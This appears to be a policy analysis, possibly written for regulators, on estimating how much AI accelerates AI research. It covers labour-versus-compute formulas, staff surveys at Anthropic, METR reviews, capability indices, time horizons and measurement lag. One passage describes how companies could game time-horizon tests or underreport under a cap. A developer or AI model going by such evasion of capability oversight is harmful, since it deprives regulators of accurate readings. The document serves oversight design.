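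The formula shows why this argument is strong. Ignoring staff quality, the slow corporation has 1/250 of the ordinary company's labour, and the automated company has 2,500 times as much. With an exponent of −1, the slow corporation makes about 1/125 of the ordinary company's progress, while the automated company makes only twice as much. Anyone who accepts the ceiling of 2 must therefore believe that today's companies happen to be at a point where losing labour would slow progress drastically but adding it would barely help. Cobb-Douglas gives less lopsided results, with the slow corporation making about 1/16 of the ordinary company's progress and the automated company 50 times as much.

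Companies might be at such a point because they hired people and bought chips until they weren't badly short of either. But the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, and researchers kept finding good uses for it.

A better reply is that researchers had those twelve years to adapt. The slow corporation fails partly because it has to use methods that suit a different mix of people and chips. If AI research had always had plenty of chips and little time, researchers would have automated more of the routine choices and designed training runs that finish in a day. The slow corporation would then do better, so its failure makes labour look more important than it is. An automated company would also need time to adapt, and its speedup might grow as it adapted.

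Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how fast software would progress in the long run after full automation, if progress did not keep accelerating. Because research keeps getting harder, steady progress requires growing effort. Today that effort grows as companies hire people. After automation it would grow with computing power, because more chips can run more AI researchers and train better ones. The calculator also accounts for better software enabling more research. This feedback multiplies the speed by 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r is the returns to research, as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, for example, the feedback doubles the speed.

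Davidson's quick best guesses give a software multiplier of 3.3. If software accounts for half of AI progress, the overall multiplier is about 2.1, slightly above a cap of 2 even without an intelligence explosion. The same reasoning implies that if researchers become four times as productive and then stay there, progress speeds up at first but slows again as the easier problems run out. The 1.6 calculated earlier therefore describes the period just after the speedup, and a company would have to update it regularly.

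For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading companies, to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much research labour. The researchers thought overall AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times faster. For the same 900-fold increase, the exponent of −1 gives an overall multiplier of 1.5 and Cobb-Douglas gives 15.5, so the interviews left the range of estimates about as wide as before.

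The reasons they gave are more useful than their numbers. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. But they saw ways to learn more from each chip-hour, such as catching subtle bugs and stopping hopeless runs early. Small experiments would benefit most, because their code often costs more to write than to run. However, they cannot always replace large ones, because some techniques work only at scale. For instance, training on human feedback works on GPT-3 but may not improve a model as small as GPT-2.

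The interviewers found the five through their own contacts and spoke with them in March 2024. Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

Even with unlimited chips, a larger research force might not speed up research in proportion to its size. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that make the same discovery are no more useful than one. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try a change, see the result and try again. Many steps in a training run must also wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making any single run finish sooner.

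The usual formulas account for crowding by making each extra researcher worth less, but they still let progress become arbitrarily fast if the workforce is large enough. Even under the harsh assumption that useful work rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.4, a hundred times as many researchers do 6.3 times as much useful work, and ten thousand times as many do 40 times as much. Trammell argues instead that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at any one time. Better tools raise this limit, and AI agents may raise it a lot, because they can share code, logs and even whole memories without training each other. If the limit rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers, it will eventually hold progress back.

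Copies of one model may also think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Experiments could measure these effects. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. A company could also vary the number of chips in the same experiment. If doubling the agents helps much less than doubling the chips, either the exponent is low or the agents are getting in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would help show which.

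Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these constraints. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether extra work was replacing experiments or whether Anthropic was adding chips fast enough to keep up with its researchers. If it was adding chips, acceleration could still reach a limit once the chip supply stopped growing.

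## Estimating the multiplier by asking researchers

A company needs months to collect good records of time and experiments, and outsiders rarely see them. Asking researchers how much AI helps takes a few days, and it works even for a model available only inside the company.

Researchers can describe what they use AI for, where it fails and whether it helps more than it did a year ago. They cannot observe how long their work would have taken without it, and they tend to overestimate the speedup, by about 40 percentage points in METR's first trial. A researcher also sees only part of what drives progress. Someone who writes code four times as fast may not know whether the company has enough chips to test it. Survey answers are therefore better evidence about the labour speedup than about the progress multiplier.

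Even if researchers estimated each person's speedup perfectly, averaging their answers would not give the company's speedup. Suppose a project used to take equal time from an engineer and a reviewer, and AI makes the engineer eight times as fast but doesn't help the reviewer. The geometric mean of 8 and 1, the usual way to average multipliers, is 2.8. But the project takes a little over half its old time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

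### The first surveys

In late 2024 *AI 2027* asked four researchers who worked on the most advanced AI models what productivity multiplier AI was giving to algorithmic progress, compared with having only models from 2022 or earlier. The median answer was 1.15. The question mixed two quantities, since "productivity" suggests labour and "algorithmic progress" suggests the software multiplier. Judging by their other answers, at least two of the four missed the difference.

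For December 2024, the forecasters used a multiplier of 1.05 in their own scenario. They went lower than the survey result because the scenario's baseline included the use of AI models from 2023, because they thought respondents had not allowed enough for progress speeding up less than labour, and because they gave some weight to their own views. These reasons are sensible, but the forecasters had no fixed rule for the correction, which removed two thirds of the reported gain. Anyone running a survey that feeds into a legal limit should set the rule for any such correction before the answers arrive.

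In 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was its best model, Anthropic surveyed its own staff and reported a productivity gain of 50%. In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked people how AI tools had affected their productivity twelve months earlier, with answers in bands such as 0–20% more work done in the same time. The answers rely on year-old memories and don't show whether the extra work was worth doing.

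### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reported a survey of 16 employees. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. As multipliers, that is a range from 1.3 to 8, a mean of 2.5 and a median of 2. With so few respondents, one high estimate can noticeably change the mean. If the person who answered 8 had answered 2, the mean would have been about 2.1.

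In a podcast interview the same month, Dario Amodei guessed that coding models were giving a total speedup of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months before. His guess and his staff's median of 2 may both have been right, because a labour speedup of 2 gives an overall multiplier of 1.2 under the equal weights and Cobb-Douglas formula used earlier. Anyone who mistook the staff's median for a progress multiplier would have placed Anthropic at a cap of 2.

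Anthropic also asked the 16 respondents whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on these answers to conclude that the model was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found the survey too weak to support this conclusion.

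The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. The framing may also have pushed answers down. Staff knew from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

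Five of the 16 chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, and others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Questioning only the high answers is a problem even without pressure, because a company that does so will never find the low answers that should have been higher.

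One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR dropped the complaint from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based that on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A company that has to judge a new internal model by itself has neither kind of evidence.

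### The fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic reported two surveys in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had in February, but this time it did not follow up with them.

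The other was the March poll behind the fourfold figure. According to METR, it was a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat service. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. But METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think of all their current tasks, which gives a higher number. Anthropic later wrote that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

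Anthropic estimated an overall progress multiplier below 2, rather than treating the 4 as the multiplier. It cautioned in its system card that productivity gains on individual tasks do not translate "one-for-one" into faster research. Anthropic thought that reaching 2 this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one its staff reported.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes both the fourfold figure and the conversion. It proposes a test of what the figure means, in which Anthropic could give up all AI help and in exchange every technical employee would get four hours of work done in each hour, without tiring. The speedup would apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. If AI makes the staff four times as productive, Anthropic should have no preference between this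 offer and its present situation.

The test is useful because it covers the whole job. An engineer who codes ten times as fast but spends half the week in meetings would gladly take the offer, so AI is worth less than a factor of 4 to them. Writing code that nobody needed also doesn't raise the estimate. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that Anthropic would be indifferent at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

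Redwood lists other things that people might mean by a fourfold gain. They might mean that AI is as useful as quadrupling the workforce with people of the same skill, which is worth less than quadrupling everyone's speed because more people have to coordinate. Or they might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. People also sometimes cite the share of work that AI does, but a company isn't necessarily ten times as fast because AI writes 90% of its code.

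The dispute about the conversion depends on how much labour matters for software progress. Redwood uses the formula from the previous section, in which labour has a weight of 0.55, and assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from software:

overall multiplier = (⅔ × 4^0.55) + (⅓ × 1) ≈ 1.8

It also calls weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies all three weights to the staff's figure and to Redwood's, with computing power unchanged.

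| Weight of labour | Overall multiplier if the labour speedup is 4 | Overall multiplier if the labour speedup is 1.55 | Labour speedup needed for an overall multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

If the staff were right about the labour speedup, Anthropic could have been well below a cap of 2 or slightly above it, depending on which weight is correct. If Redwood was right, the company was far below the cap whichever weight is correct. Knowing the actual labour speedup would therefore mostly settle whether Anthropic was below the cap in that period.

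Anthropic's claim that it would need about ten times the reported gain implies a labour speedup of around 40. In Redwood's formula, that requires a weight of only about 0.25. Anthropic may believe that a shortage of experiments holds back progress more than this formula allows, and an exponent of −1 would make the cap impossible to reach. Or it may have meant that its staff would report a speedup of 40 when the real figure was much lower. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

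Redwood also complained that the system card gave almost no details of the poll, although the poll was nearly the only direct public evidence about how much an unreleased model was speeding up research. Anthropic published more about the method in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, and described the question in June.

The estimate of 4 is probably too high, as Anthropic expects and Kwa's central guess of 2.5 suggests. Anthropic's checks of individual claims also suggest an overestimate. In the first weeks of internal use, employees said several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up mainly on positive claims,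 so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated.

Anthropic's verdict on Mythos Preview depended less on either survey than on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. The company admitted that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement. The August risk report's figure of less than 2, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also covers, is for the research as a whole, so it is compatible with a labour speedup of either 2 or 4.

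### More work or more valuable work

From February to April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR tried to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on value. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. METR then asked in three ways how much more value they produced with AI, where value meant whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

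The first version of the value question was how many months someone would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of the person, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The third was what fraction of that value the person could have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should answer one half to the third version, but answers to the first and third did not match well. The wording alone can therefore shift the result noticeably.

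The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group. METR suspects this is because its employees had learned from its trials how easily people overestimate the help they get from AI, although the employees may also do different work or have overcorrected.

METR examined the seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of another two and lacked the information to judge two more. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value.

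These results may not apply to AI companies. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. People outside the leading companies probably gain more from AI than frontier researchers do, because their projects depend less on scarce computing power. METR would like the companies to run similar surveys, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity as well as researchers.

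### A questionnaire for a cap

Better wording would remove some of these problems. A company in a hurry might ask:

> How much more productive does AI make you?

The team in the earlier example, which used to work 100 hours a week, could truthfully answer 1.9 if it thought of its old work and 3.4 if it thought of its present work. A repaired version names a project, a baseline and a unit:

> Think of the project named above, which you finished last month. If nobody on it had used any AI tools, how many working days would your team have needed for an equally useful result? Assume the same people and computing power.

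The company should draw the project at random from its records, because people asked to choose an example may pick the one where AI helped most. "Any AI tools" needs a definition that includes agents started by colleagues. The rest of the questionnaire could be short:

1. How many working days did the project actually take, counting everyone's time and all checking and repair of AI's work?
2. Would your team have done this project without AI? (Yes, a smaller version, or no.)
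3. Consider all your work of the last three months. Without AI tools, how many months would you have needed to produce work of the same value?
4. *Research leads only:* Consider how much our best internal model has improved in the last six months. With the same staff and computing power but no AI tools, how many months would that improvement have taken? Explain briefly how you got from faster work to faster progress.
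5. *Research leads only:* How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that our AI progress is now at least twice as fast as it would be without AI tools?

Questions 1 to 3 are about labour, and question 4 is about progress. A research lead who answers "nine months" to question 4 is reporting an overall multiplier of 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5. Only people who know how the company uses its chips can answer question 4 sensibly, and they should see the figures on experiments and computing power first. The explanation can reveal the mistake from 2024. If a lead reports the same multiplier for labour and progress without giving a reason, someone should check that the lead understood the difference.

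Respondents should also give a low and a high figure for every number, each with about a one-in-ten chance that the truth lies beyond it. This shows whether someone who answers 2 is almost certain that the truth is between 1.8 and 2.2, or thinks it is somewhere between 1 and 5. Question 5 asks for a percentage, which avoids the problem with the Opus 4.6 survey, where probabilities below 50% could not be told apart.

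Comparing today's work with work done without AI is hard, and some recent recruits have never worked without it. The company could instead ask them to compare today's tools with last year's, and multiply the yearly answers together. If AI made people 1.5 times as productive in the first year, and the second year's tools made them 1.6 times as productive again, the total is 2.4. Errors multiply too, so a company should use this method only for people who cannot make the direct comparison. It should also wait a few weeks after a new model arrives before asking researchers for estimates, because people notice the tasks that have just become fast before they notice the slow ones that remain.

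Employees have reasons to skew their answers. Many own shares in the company, and a high answer could slow their work under a cap. An outside evaluator should therefore collect the responses, as Redwood suggests, and give the company only totals for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous. The evaluator can ask people what they meant, but should choose them at random from all respondents and publish the results from before and after those conversations. It should also report missing answers separately.

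The evaluator can then check the answers against logs. Suppose someone reports that a project took 10 working days and would have taken 30 without AI, a speedup of 3. If the logs show 12 days of that person's time and 3 of a reviewer's, the speedup falls to 2. The 30 days are still a guess. The evaluator can test such guesses on tasks that the company has randomly assigned to people working without AI, by asking staff beforehand how long each will take. If tasks that staff expect to take 30 days usually take 20, the project's estimated speedup drops to 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.3.

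This check works best on small and medium-sized projects, since no company will do a major one without AI just to test a survey. It also needs people who know the work well enough to estimate how long it would take without AI. As agents start and finish more projects by themselves, fewer employees will be able to make that estimate. The evaluator should report the share of sampled projects that nobody could estimate, because a rising share is evidence of automation that the average speedup would miss.

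## Reading the multiplier from the pace of AI capabilities

Time logs, experiment records and surveys measure the inputs to AI research or people's opinions of it. An evaluator can also measure the output by tracking how fast a company's models are improving. This measurement reflects every bottleneck and lucky idea, even those nobody has noticed, but the evaluator can't tell from it how much of the progress came from AI.

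The evaluator first measures the current rate of progress and divides it by the baseline rate. If a company used to gain 15 points a year on some scale and now gains 30, the ratio is 2. The evaluator then adjusts for the extra progress that would have happened without AI, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic:

progress multiplier = ratio ÷ (1 + (ratio − 1) × share of the extra progress not caused by AI)

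News reports tend to give only the ratio of the new pace to the old one, not the share of the increase that AI caused. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The multiplier could be anywhere from 1, if AI caused none of the extra progress, to 2, if AI caused all of it.

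### Putting old and new models on one scale

No single test works for long. New models soon answer almost everything correctly, and old ones fail almost everything on the harder tests that replace it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many tests into one scale, using a statistical method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form:

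chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter a describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can then appear on the same scale even if no test is informative about both, because models from the years between link them. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

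According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

A weakness of any such index is that a rise from 160 to 170 may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. A doubled slope therefore means that progress is twice as fast only on that index's scale. A rule that relies on an index would have to name the index and its version.

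### The computing power needed for a fixed result

The other way to measure results is to choose a level of performance and track how much computing power it takes to train a model that reaches it. Suppose it took 9,000 units two years ago, 3,000 a year later and 333 today. The requirement fell threefold in the first year and ninefold in the second. Because these gains compound, the evaluator has to divide logarithms:

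ratio = log 9 ÷ log 3 = 2

Dividing 9 by 3 would give 3, which is wrong, because a ninefold fall is just two threefold falls in a row.

This measure leaves out growth in computing power, so it gives the software multiplier. An index gives the overall multiplier, because a model trained on more chips scores higher. If computing power grew threefold in both years of the example, effective compute grew ninefold (3 × 3) in the first year and 27-fold (3 × 9) in the second. The overall ratio is then log 27 ÷ log 9, or 1.5.

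Outsiders can rarely make this calculation for leading models, because companies keep their training figures confidential. A company could make it by training a model to the same modest level of capability every six months, using its best current methods. This would miss methods that help only in very large training runs.

Prices are easier to find. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. But prices are a poor substitute here because they also depend on cheaper chips and companies' profit margins, and they reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it.

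### The 2024 speedup

The clearest acceleration on record in AI capabilities began before AI could do much AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: Epoch's own index, the length of task that models can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits the past well but predicts badly.

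The first three measures had accelerated. Two separate straight lines fit these measures best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its data best. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

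The multiplier was probably close to 1 the whole time, although a ratio of 2 to 3 would alarm anyone who read it as the multiplier. The change coincided with a new way of training, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers, and with letting models use more computing power to answer. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused the change.

### Anthropic's faster trend

Anthropic's own acceleration came later. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, reported a ratio between the slopes of a later and an earlier trend line, which depended heavily on where the later line began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the ratio for two starting points. When the later line begins at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. When it begins at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio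 of 4.28, but that line covers only the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so it mostly describes a single model. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research.

Fist and Khan point out a conflict between the higher trend in Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card and the lack of any speedup in Epoch AI's index by August. The two findings may be compatible, because a company that is catching up can accelerate without the world's best models improving any faster.

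That is roughly what happened, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer. The world's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, whose models then held the lead. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled and the company took the lead. Each company sped up once. The best scores are not now rising four times as fast as before 2024, as they would be if AI help had doubled the pace on top of the earlier doubling.

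METR's November ratio for Anthropic, which covers progress since October 2025, was 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the ratio to be about 2 but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the fall to 1.4 when METR included all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

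Epoch AI's index may now be starting to rise faster too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. One score above the trend does not establish that the trend has steepened, but a few more like it would weaken nostalgebraist's argument.

### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon is currently doubling about every 3.6 months.

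An evaluator gets the ratio by dividing the old doubling time by the new one. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023. Using the whole record as the baseline gives a ratio of 1.8, but using the period since 2023 gives only 1.2. METR has also added harder tasks since January, so part of the difference between the old and new doubling times may come from the change in tests.

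The essay *METR Time Horizons* noted early in 2026 that the doubling time for recent models had already fallen to about 3.5 months. It predicted that the doubling time would rise back towards seven months in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly expand the new kind of training. The November figure shows that this had not happened yet. AI help may have offset the slowdown, or the slowdown may be late, and the doubling time alone doesn't show which.

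Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) says that the error bars on a horizon have usually been about a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider for the best models it tested. But if every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the time between doublings doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, while one plausible error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

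However, equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would seem to speed up as they passed through this easy range and slow down afterwards. The best models had passed it by March 2025, when their horizon was about an hour. A baseline that includes the easy range is too fast, which makes today's ratio look too small.

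### How much of the ratio comes from AI

More computing power is the first alternative explanation to check. Growth at a constant rate doesn't explain an acceleration, because it produces a straight line on a capability index. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. METR found that training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli's explanation could still hold, because a company can give its researchers more chips for experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

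A new training method is harder to rule out as an explanation. Nostalgebraist suspects Anthropic's speedup is the 2024 speedup a year late. METR partly agrees about late 2025, when it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed. It does not agree about the current pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and METR says it had no decisive evidence.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some recent progress came from AI research becoming easier, for instance because the new training worked so well. A company then gets more from every hour of work, whether people or AI do it, so its ratio rises even if its multiplier doesn't.

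Hiring matters too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. A third researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it did not involve AI.

A one-time jump from a single large model can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company usually gains 15 points a year, and one unusually big model adds another 8. That year's gain is 23 points, a ratio of about 1.5, but the next year's ratio is back to 1. Mythos Preview may have been a jump of this kind. When dprkay refitted METR's chart to allow for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still about 1.6 times the old one. So a jump might explain some of the 1.9, but probably not all.

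The table shows what the ratios would mean if AI caused 80% of the extra progress, as METR guesses for Anthropic, or only half of it.

| Reading from November 2026 | Ratio | Multiplier if AI caused 80% | Multiplier if AI caused half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, its own models | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's index, all developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| METR's overall judgement, low figure | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
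| METR's overall judgement, high figure | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Time horizon, compared with the whole record | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Time horizon, compared with the period since 2023 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Only METR's high figure, combined with its guess of 80%, would put Anthropic above an overall cap of 2. Anthropic was probably below such a cap in the autumn, but there was too much uncertainty for a regulator to safely assume so.

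The next change in Anthropic's slope should help show whether AI is speeding up its research. A new training method gives one lasting increase in pace, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the slope rise again. If the slope rises a second time without a new method or a burst of spending, AI help would be the most likely cause.

### Comparing results with labour

An evaluator can also use an estimate from results to work out the implied labour speedup, then compare it with surveys and time logs. Cotra does this with METR's finding. If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, software progress must be about two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power has not sped up. If labour and experiments matter equally under a Cobb-Douglas formula, the labour speedup is the square of that, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises the figure to about 10, because faster research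 uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more work.

Ten is much higher than Kwa's central guess of 2.5 for the spring. It is close to 12, the highest answer in informal polls of Anthropic's staff in October, but METR gave those polls little weight because people had not thought hard about their answers.

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If the overall multiplier is 1.6 instead, the software multiplier is 2.2 and the labour speedup is 2.2², or about 5, before allowing for discoveries getting harder to make. Better models since the spring could plausibly explain the remaining difference from Kwa's guess. But if good time records show a labour speedup of only 2, an evaluator should doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

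### What the tests leave out

Epoch AI found acceleration only in measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Both fields are easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, such as clicking through websites, than for software tasks.

A fixed gap of this kind wouldn't change the ratio, because it would affect the old and new rates in the same proportion, but a difference in growth rate would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from these tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real ones and 41 times Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's real task length also grew much more slowly than projected. If that pattern holds, an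 index that relies on checkable tasks will overstate how fast AI is improving at research.

The pace of capabilities can also understate the multiplier. In August, an unreleased Anthropic model was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, or about a month of progress, according to Mowshowitz. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic gave it few general skills because it was meant for internal use. An index of general ability could therefore miss the model that matters most for speeding up research.

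Companies can also influence their scores. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 tasks covered an important part of the time-horizon range, and that public descriptions of such tasks would let a company train for them. Companies now want high scores, but a cap would give them a reason to want low ones, and they might not fully test a strong internal model. The evaluator should choose the tests, keep some of them secret and run them on every large internal model. Chan and colleagues also recommend combining several kinds of measure, so that the weaknesses of any one matter less.

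### How late the reading comes

A rate of progress is an average over some period, so it lags behind the multiplier when the multiplier is rising. Suppose a company's multiplier has always been 1, and then starts to double every six months. After six months it reaches 2, but its average over the past 18 months is only about 1.15, because the multiplier was still 1 for the first 12 of them. Davidson's test, whether three years of progress have happened in 18 months, uses a period of this length.

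After t months, for t below 18, the average is:

average = ((18 − t) + (6 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/6) − 1)) ÷ 18

The first term is the number of months still in the period from before the rise, and the second is the total progress since the rise began. The average does not reach 2 until 13.2 months after the rise began, when the terms are 4.8 and 31.1. By then the actual multiplier is 2^(13.2/6), or about 4.6.

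A shorter period gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The last column of the table below is for another company, whose multiplier stays at 1.5 and which complies with a cap of 2. The figures in that column assume that the baseline is 15 index points a year, that the evaluator compares one score at the start of the period with one at the end, and that each score has a typical error of 2 points.

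| Averaging period | Months until the average reads 2 | Actual multiplier by then | Chance that the company at 1.5 reads 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 13.2 | 4.6 | under 0.01% |
| 12 months | 11.3 | 3.7 | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 8.8 | 2.8 | 9% |
| 3 months | 7.5 | 2.4 | 25% |

At the baseline rate, a company gains only 3.75 points in three months, while the combined error of two scores is about 2.8 points. Using more models and tests would reduce the error, but few companies finish several major models in three months.

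The real delay is longer, because a better research method improves scores only after someone has trained a model with it. If that takes three months, the multiplier will have reached about 6.5 by the time the 18-month average reaches 2. Dprkay guesses that improvements to a model's initial training take perhaps three to six months longer to show up than improvements to its later training. The delay matters less if the multiplier rises slowly. If it doubled only once a year, it would be about 3.2 when the 18-month average reached 2, not counting training time.

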